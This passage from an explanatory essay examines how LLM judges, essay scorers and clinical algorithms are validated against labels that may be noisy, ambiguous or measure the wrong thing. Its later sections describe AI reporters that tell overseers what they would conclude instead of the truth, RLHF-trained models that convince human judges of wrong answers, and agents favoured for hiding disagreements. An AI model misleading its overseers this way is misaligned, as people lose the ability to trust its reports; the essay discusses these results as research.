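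Averaging several raters reduces only the random part of their error. With four raters per answer, the perfect measure's correlation rises to 0.82 and the other judge's to 0.94, so the perfect measure still scores lower. More raters are worth paying for when noise is the main problem, but they cannot correct a mistake that all of them make.

Real labels can be noisier than in this example. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three LLMs on the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. One examiner's weighted kappa with the other two was only 0.38 and 0.29, while pairs of LLMs averaged 0.71. Most of the difference came from that one examiner. The other two examiners reached 0.76 on another agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which is within the LLMs' range of 0.73 to 0.80.

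The LLMs' greater consistency does not show that they graded better. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, and the examiner who disagreed may have noticed something that everyone else missed. Three answers to a single question also caused much of the human disagreement. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs.

A panel of judges can also err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four LLM judges assessed whether medical AI systems had expressed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, all four LLMs were more permissive than the stricter clinician. A majority vote cannot cancel an error that most of the voters share. A more cautious rule, such as requiring unanimity, looked better than a majority vote, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis because the sample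 was so small.

The choice of clinician as the standard also matters. The study's author agreed with one clinician on 47 of the 50 answers, for a kappa of 0.88, but the two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, so the 83% partly reflects how varied their answers were.

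### Agreement depends on the test set

The choice of test items can change the result just as much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges from nine providers. They used three public benchmarks: MT-Bench, which provides human preferences; JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer; and RewardBench, which contains pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. None of the judges was released after March 2026, and the researchers switched off or restricted the models' reasoning where they could.

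On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Judges on MT-Bench can choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If these verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is about one third, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, well above 0.51.

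Ties probably account for most of the remaining difference. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 reached 66% agreement with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. This is close to the values in the newer audit. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap between raw agreement and kappa was only 6 to 21 points.

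Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human preference labels in MT-Bench at almost the same rate, 84.8% and 84.1%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, Claude agreed with 95.6% and Llama with 66.4%. A company that wanted a judge of correctness would have seen almost no difference between the two models from their MT-Bench scores.

Llama fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but its full rankings show that Llama fell 15. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. But noise cannot explain why Claude's kappa rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench while Llama's fell from 0.47 to 0.28.

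Norman and colleagues also found judges that were highly repeatable and badly biased. They gave each judge the same pairs several times to measure its agreement with itself, then swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement of 0.992, the highest of any judge tested, but one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons, when each would have won half without position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased, with a self-agreement of 0.988 and about 62% of wins going to one position. The high self-agreement is expected because the team ran the judges at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

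The judges showed little sign of length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while older studies had found much larger effects. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of length, so the bias could reappear with another prompt.

They recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat the evaluation at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. These checks take little effort and would have exposed both Llama's weakness and Qwen's bias, but they would be less useful to a company that wants to measure helpfulness to its own customers, since neither kind of benchmark measures that.

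### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

A judge's correlation with true quality depends on how much quality varies across the test set, even when the judge makes the same errors. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and are unrelated to quality. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's scores correlate 0.89 with it. On a set of more similar answers, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.71. Psychologists call this range restriction. A developer can therefore raise a judge's correlation by adding very bad answers to the test set.

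The same effect can mislead developers who assess a judge without any labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined three statistics calculated from the judge's verdicts alone. The test used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, and each question had a checklist of ten statements. Zhu built each answer from a known selection of the statements, often replacing an omitted statement with a similar but different sentence. The correct verdicts were therefore known without human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which statements each answer contained. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those answers were wrong.

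One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the items in a test rank the people or answers being tested. Its formula is

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*s*²),

where *K* is the number of checklist items, *p* is the share of answers that receive credit for an item, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), and KR-20 is 0. If answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the verdicts are correct.

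Zhu calculated each statistic twice, first with the judge's verdicts and then with the correct ones. In the table, an answer passes if it contains at least five of the ten statements.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index at the pass mark | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

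The KR-20 of 0.52 does not show that the judge is unreliable, because a perfect judge would receive almost the same value. On the next two statistics, the judge with errors scores slightly higher than the perfect one. Only the statistic in the last row distinguishes the two judges, and calculating it requires correct labels.

The dependability index compares how far the answers' underlying scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. It can be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision because both run from 0 to 1 and depend on a pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist items as a sample and estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result from the complete set of possible items. An exam board may want to know this because a candidate could have faced different questions, but the developer here wants to know whether the judge applied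 the ten chosen items correctly.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. The near-identical values on the real answers were partly a coincidence, because random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. The judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which pushed KR-20 back up, but a developer could not have known this from the final value alone.

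Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with a statement about an expansion valve, though the answer never mentioned a valve. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

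Zhu tested only one judge, on artificial answers that repeated the checklist statements word for word. The error rate would probably be higher on ordinary writing. The point about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it does not depend on that rate.

### When more than one answer is right

The calculations so far assume that each item has one correct label, even if raters sometimes miss it, but for many constructs this is false. A joke about someone's accent may be toxic if a stranger tells it and harmless between friends, and the comment alone may not show which it is. A careful rater can think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable. If the form allows only one label, the rater has to pick, and the validation study records that choice as the correct answer.

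*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. For example, an invented set of 100 comments might contain 20 that are clearly toxic, 50 that are clearly harmless and 30 that could reasonably be called either. Human raters, forced to choose, label those 30 "not toxic". Judge A treats both labels as defensible for the 30 but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B treats only "not toxic" as defensible and picks it.

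Judge B matches all 100 human labels, while Judge A matches 70. Kappa ranks them the same way, at 1 for Judge B and 0.4 for Judge A. Suppose a website wants to hide every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, and asks each judge to list all the defensible labels. Judge A correctly flags 50 comments, while Judge B flags only 20 of them and misses the other 30. Judge B scored higher in the validation study because, when more than one label was defensible, it chose the same one as the raters, which has no value to this website.

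A forced choice doesn't record whether a rater would also have accepted the other label. If 40% of raters choose "toxic", all of them might have accepted the other label too, or none of them might have. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced choices unless the form includes instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. Without those instructions, collecting more ratings on the same form doesn't show which pattern is correct.

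The experiments covered nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using ratings that allowed several answers. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity when ratings allowed several answers but ranked seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices but was 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small.

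These figures depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the LLMs' own behaviour, which varied widely. When rating the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimated probability that a model which chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments give strong evidence that the problem can be serious, but they cannot show how often real raters behave in ways that cause it.

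The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Another is to ask for every acceptable answer, although this takes raters more effort. Developers who already have a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate the missing ratings for the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete information. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with the full spread of human ratings instead of the majority label. This keeps some record of which items divided the raters, but it doesn't show whether they disagreed with each other or each thought both answers were reasonable.

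## What if the labels record something else?

Labels can be consistent, unambiguous and free of clerical errors, and still record a different quantity from the one people want. An evaluator can then match its labels perfectly and still be wrong, and a held-out set of the same labels won't reveal the error because it records the same wrong quantity. The limits on correlation calculated earlier allow for this but don't show how it arises. In two well-known medical cases, the labels were deaths and hospital bills, so careless raters were not to blame.

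### Deaths that care prevented

In 1995 a team that included Rich Caruana was building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. The labels recorded which patients had died. Caruana's neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, which means that for a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time.

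Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a second algorithm, trained on the same records, that produced human-readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the likely reason was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate below that of pneumonia patients overall. The network also rated asthmatics as low-risk, so a hospital that followed its scores would have given them lower priority for the treatment that had reduced their death rate.

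A hypothetical example shows why testing did not catch this. Suppose that on an ordinary ward 20% of the asthmatics and 10% of the other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatics' rate to 5%. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics matches both the original records and held-out records from the same hospital, because the asthmatics in both sets went to intensive care. A model that predicted 20%, the risk without intensive care that doctors need to know, would appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of four, and collecting more records would only strengthen that impression.

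Tal criticises what he calls the label-matching conception of accuracy, which treats a model as accurate to the extent that it matches the labels in a reliable and representative dataset. Doctors deciding whom to admit want to know how patients would compare if everyone received the same care, not whether a patient will in fact die, which depends partly on the treatment the doctors are about to choose. No hospital has records of that comparison, because patients did not all receive the same care. Tal calls the difference between the variable that decision makers have in mind and the variable that the labels record target specification bias.

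Better record-keeping would not remove this bias, because even a perfect list of deaths would describe patients who had received different care. A more careful clerk or a better test can correct only labels that are wrong, such as a death entered as a survival or a cancer missed by a biopsy.

Whether agreement with held-out labels is good evidence depends on the decision the model is used for. A manager who wants to forecast next winter's deaths under existing practice needs exactly what the labels record, so the AUC of 0.86 is good evidence for that purpose. A defender of the usual practice could argue that machine learning is meant to find patterns in the actual world, and that Caruana's network found them. Tal answers that even an ideal label is only an operationalisation of the variable that matters to the user, which is convincing for hospital admissions.

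Comparing patients' risk under equal care may not be quite right for admissions either. A patient who is likely to die with or without admission is at high risk but may gain little from a hospital bed. Ideally, doctors would know how much difference admission makes to each patient, which the records capture even less directly.

### Bills in place of illness

American health systems face a similar problem when they choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. They want the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so they assume the sickest patients benefit most and use commercial algorithms to predict who those will be. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

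In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm used a patient's claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for review.

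Black and White patients who received the same score from the algorithm went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

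The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

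They then tested what would happen if the developer changed only the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of the remaining data.

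| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. A developer who looked only at overall performance might reasonably have chosen any of them, but the share of Black patients in the group is nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

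Doctors' reviews corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Selecting at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

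This is strong evidence that a better label can remove much of an error without changing the training method. But the number of conditions that flare up is also an imperfect measure of need, because good care prevents flare-ups and can make patients look healthier than they would be without it, as intensive care did for the asthmatics.

### A judge with the wrong question

With an LLM judge, the wording of the prompt can cause the same mismatch. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws Carson Rodrigues's earlier claim of "contamination", in which one agent's mistake spreads to its teammates. The claim came from an experiment, reported in June 2026, on teams of language-model agents that shared a task. Sending every agent's output to its teammates appeared to raise the rate of hallucination (false statements by a model) from 0.492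 to 0.658.

The June runs did not save the agents' outputs, so Rodrigues rescored a later, unpublished version of the experiment. In its main task, a planner, a booking agent and a travel advisor prepared a trip together. Rodrigues had deliberately given the booking agent the wrong destination and airport. An LLM judge received six correct facts about the trip and flagged each one that an output contradicted. In trials where the agents exchanged no messages, the judge flagged 28.9% of the facts it checked. When every agent saw its teammates' outputs, it flagged 55.4%.

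Under its instructions, the judge counted any incompatible statement, so if the planner wrote that the booking agent had the wrong city, the judge could flag the planner for mentioning that city. In October 2026 Rodrigues asked three newer judges from different companies to separate wrong values an agent asserted from those it attributed to somebody else. The judges labelled 1,832 outputs from several versions of the experiment. The table gives the results for the travel task with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

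| Share of facts | No messages | All outputs shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value mentioned (new judges) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges' rate of mentions is the sum of the attributed and asserted rates, so its change is the sum of their changes, 0.220 − 0.021 = 0.200 after rounding. An agent can report a teammate's mistake only if it sees the mistake, so sharing outputs increased the judge's error as well as the agents' knowledge of one another. The whole increase in error was included in the estimated effect. If the agents had reported each other's mistakes equally often in both conditions, the reports would have raised the rate equally in both and left the difference unchanged.

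The destination and airport made up two of the six facts, and the planner and advisor wrote five of the eight outputs that the judge scored in each trial. If all five outputs mentioned both wrong values, this distortion would raise the rate by 2/6 × 5/8 = 0.208, even if neither agent believed them. Reports by these two agents actually added 0.204 to the rate. Of their 50 outputs, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

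Better judges alone did not solve the problem. The verdicts of the three newer models still showed a large increase in mentions, and their combined verdicts on mentions agreed with the original judge's at a kappa of 0.71, which a researcher could easily have taken as validation. The result changed only when Rodrigues changed the question the judges had to answer.

The corrected result is less certain than the fact that the original judge erred. No human has checked the new labels, although Rodrigues plans to have a person label 120 outputs. The prompts also told agents to point out conflicts, which may have made them report conflicts unusually often. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition with two Claude models as judges. The rate at which agents asserted a wrong value fell by 0.051 when counting only the cases both judges flagged, but rose by 0.016 when counting cases either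 judge flagged. A small amount of real contamination is therefore possible, though far less than the original judge's figure of 0.265.

The mistake could also lead a developer to choose the worse system. In 16 trials per condition, with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents and the same model as judge, sharing outputs raised the rate of mentions from 0.345 to 0.573 but lowered the rate of assertions from 0.156 to 0.018. A developer who minimised mentions would have rejected the condition in which agents asserted fewer errors, and would have favoured agents that hid their disagreements.

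### Labels that record approval

When people label an answer as correct, the label records their conclusion, which is usually close enough to the truth if they can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers what happens when they cannot. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would leave the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there.

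To predict the footage correctly, the model must represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another component, called a reporter, that uses the model's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People label the training examples, which are limited to situations simple enough for them to judge with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator answers according to what the model represents as happening. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and gives that answer. When people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ when the footage misleads people, and those are the cases in which the diamond's owner needs the reporter.

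When the labels contain human mistakes, a human simulator can score higher than a direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 20 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 980 labels, or 98%, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Held-out labels with the same kind of mistakes would also favour the human simulator. Careful raters would sometimes disagree with an evaluator that relied on a surface feature such as length, but they would never disagree with the human simulator.

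One remedy is to collect labels that record the truth even where an ordinary observer would be fooled. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that copies a naive observer, but not one that simulates the best conclusion any person could reach, because the operator's tricks all rely on ideas that people can understand. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the model might still use some fact that neither the people nor their assistants had learned. They conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem in the worst case.

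"In the worst case" means that the authors reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They do not claim that training usually produces human simulators, and they write that it is "not obvious" which reporter it would find. But their argument does show that a high score on human labels cannot establish which reporter it found.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a related effect in real training. They tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward model's scores, using programming problems and questions about long stories. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with known answers. Training made the models more convincing without making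 them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs.

Many researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead, but later work has weakened that conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all, so they had no way to check the answers and supporting arguments they scored.

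Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, in which about a third of the prompts were also cut short. They also do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

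The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Both sides agree that the reward models could not check answers against the story, but they disagree about how often developers train on such scores. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when labels record only how plausible an answer sounds, but weak evidence that RLHF normally has this effect.

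### Can better labels close the gap?

Better labels help in many cases. The new index removed 84% of the measured bias in the health algorithm, and Rodrigues's new question removed nearly all of the apparent contamination. Expert raters can help in the same way when they know something ordinary raters don't. A programmer who runs the code has better grounds for judging it than someone who skims it for three minutes. But even a lung specialist can only estimate, not observe, whether an asthmatic patient would have died on an ordinary ward, and someone then has to check that estimate.

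Comparing the evaluator with a second measure that does not share the suspected fault can help show whether a new label is an improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias this way, by comparing cost predictions with diagnoses and laboratory results. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) explain when such a comparison is informative in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Suppose the second measure depends on health need and, among people with equal need, does not depend on race. If Black and White patients with the same score differ on this measure, they must also differ in need.

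Without further assumptions, finding no difference between the groups on the second measure does not show that the labels are unbiased, because the measure may be too noisy to reveal a difference in need. The test also assumes that the second measure is free of the bias, which nobody can confirm directly because need is unobserved. For example, if Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed when they are ill, a count of diagnoses will understate their need. The gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found would then be too small, but still in the right direction.

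Researchers can compare labels without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least distorted one. A method like this can only select from the labels that researchers give it, so if all three depend on access to care, the selected label will too.

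When the target is counterfactual, Tal recommends that developers state what they want to hold equal and then investigate how actual practice departs from it. The approach comes from scientists who maintain atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide, so these scientists vary the density of the atoms in a clock and calculate what its frequency would be at zero density. A hospital cannot ethically withhold intensive care from asthmatics to see what happens, but it could compare its records with those of hospitals that treat asthmatics differently. It would have to allow for other differences between the patients.

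A replacement label must also be tested to see whether it responds to the right thing. Rodrigues compared teams that received deliberate errors with teams that did not, and the rate of asserted errors was 0.120 higher in the teams that received them. The new score can therefore detect false assertions, but 97% of the difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values. The test does not show that the judges would notice if a teammate quietly adopted those values.

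When labels record approval, the most informative test items are those that people tend to get wrong but whose correct answers can be established another way. In the earlier example, a perfect direct translator correctly answers all 20 items that people misjudged, and a perfect human simulator answers none of them correctly. Both answer the other 980 correctly, so those items can't distinguish them. Developers can build a set of informative items by planting subtle errors in programs or by hiding part of the evidence from the raters. However, they can include only mistakes that somebody can discover, so a reporter could pass the test and still repeat mistakes that nobody can discover.

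## Can an evaluator match the labels without tracking the construct?

An evaluator can match accurate labels without measuring the quality they record. Suppose trained raters mark a set of essays fairly, and the better essays are also longer and tidier. A model can reproduce the marks by measuring length and tidiness. Testing it on held-out essays from similar students will not reveal this, because the better essays there are also longer and tidier.

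Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, openly distinguished the quality of interest from what a computer could count. Page called the first a "trin", for intrinsic, and the second a "prox", for approximation. A student with good diction will probably use more uncommon words, so the share of uncommon words can be a prox for diction. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field has hardly moved beyond this scheme, and compares it to judging how well read people are by the books in their house. That guess is usually right, but people can buy books without reading them.

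### Essays written to fool a machine

E-rater, the scoring engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), works much as Page proposed. ETS runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, in which candidates write one essay on an issue and another assessing someone else's argument. E-rater counts errors in grammar, usage and spelling, and measures how long and how rare the words are. It measures organisation by the logarithm of the number of discourse units (roughly, paragraphs) and development by the logarithm of their average length. A linear regression weights these features to predict human marks.

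On ordinary essays the predictions are good. In a study summarised by ETS, one version of e-rater had no features describing an essay's content, yet its scores on issue essays correlated at 0.79 with one human rater's marks. A second human's marks correlated with the first's at 0.74. Adding two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic raised e-rater's correlation only to 0.80. According to the summary, the human raters gave content little weight. But the correlations would be much the same if the raters gave content a lot of weight and the students with the best arguments also wrote the longest, cleanest essays. Distinguishing these explanations requires essays in which the quality of the form doesn't predict the quality of the content.

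For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained e-rater's methods to writing specialists, linguists and students, and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Twenty-seven people submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers scored each essay without knowing whether its writer was aiming for too high or too low a score from e-rater.

| Essays | Correlation between two human raters | Correlation between e-rater and a human rater |
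|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRE issue essays | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary GRE argument essays | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Essays written to fool e-rater | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

A later version of e-rater scored the ordinary essays, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the human raters agreed with each other as well on the trick essays as on the ordinary ones, while e-rater did not agree with them. Writers who expected an inflated score were right about 26 of 30 essays, and eight of those gained at least two points on the six-point scale. Writers had less success lowering scores, managing it in 10 of 24 attempts.

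Repeating the same paragraphs several times was among the most effective tricks. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, notes that some of these essays received the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low marks from people. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a summary of the study that later versions of e-rater flag such repetition and send the essay to human raters.

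In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates wrote a program called BABEL that turns up to three keywords into several hundred words of nonsense. One essay that e-rater gave a 6 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." *BABEL Generator* lists the scores of 38 such essays on a practice website that used e-rater. Sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. Length seems to account for much of the difference. The four essays that received a 4 all had fewer than 540 words, while 14 of the 21 essays with at least 950 words received a 6. Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones.

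Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 engine gave most of them a 4 or a 5. In response, ETS trained a classifier on e-rater's features to detect such essays. It distinguished BABEL essays from student essays without error on a test set of 41,260. On another 434,656 student essays it flagged 90, and human raters had given all but one of those a 1 or judged them unscorable.

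The detector succeeds because BABEL's nonsense essays use much rarer words than student essays do. On e-rater's measure of word rarity, the two groups barely overlapped. The classifier therefore detects an unusual style without checking whether the sentences mean anything. E-rater's scores changed less, and a 2016 version with a new measure of coherence still gave most BABEL essays a 3, 4 or 5.

Perelman replies that no candidate could run BABEL in an exam hall, so the detector addresses a problem that doesn't arise in real exams, and that it would still miss a student who pads paragraphs with memorised rare words. Evidence on milder tricks only partly supports Perelman's argument. In one experiment that Cahill and colleagues cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

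Essays by real candidates are better evidence than either experiment. Across all candidates, e-rater's agreement with human raters had met every ETS standard. But on 4,005 issue essays written in mainland China in 2009 and 2010, e-rater's average score was 3.41 and the human average was 2.96. In every other country and ethnic group in the comparison, the two averages differed by less than 0.1. The essays from mainland China were longer than usual but contained more language errors. ETS suspects, but did not establish, that coaching schools had candidates memorise long stretches of general-purpose text. After experts reread the essays with the largest discrepancies, ETS concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length and too little to errors.

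ETS limited the harm by using e-rater as a check. If it disagreed with the human rater, a second person marked the essay, and only human marks counted. But e-rater does add useful information. Among 5,950 people who took the GRE twice, marks from one human per essay came within half a point of the other sitting's result 72.9% of the time. The figure was 76.6% with two humans per essay and 77.7% with one human and e-rater combined. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) used evidence of this kind to argue for combining the two scores, and according to current ETS guidance, GRE essays receive an e-rater score as part of their evaluation. Combining the scores is reasonable for predicting how a candidate will do next time, but it doesn't make e-rater a measure of argument.

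Generative AI has since made polished essays with thin content easy to produce. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) examined essays by ten language models from 2023 and 2024, with 200 essays from each. On average, e-rater scored every model's essays higher than professional GRE raters did. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the human raters. Essays by the original Llama, a much weaker model, averaged 4.04 and 1.82. E-rater gave about a third of Llama's essays a 5 or a 6, while the human raters gave more than a third of the same set a 1 or a 0.

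Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS, argues that this does not show a flaw in e-rater, because ETS trained it on human essays, in which strong language usually accompanies strong reasoning. That explains the error but is a weak defence. If good grammar raises the score regardless of the reasoning, e-rater was never measuring reasoning, and ordinary student essays made this hard to notice. Hao fairly adds that the problem mostly concerns unsupervised writing, since exam centres can keep AI out.

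Scorers built on language models may be harder to game. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests one that scores short answers about handling difficult situations with other people. Acuity Insights, which employs Walsh and Ivan, developed the scorer. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. With an older system, this had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average. However, adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it by 0.17.

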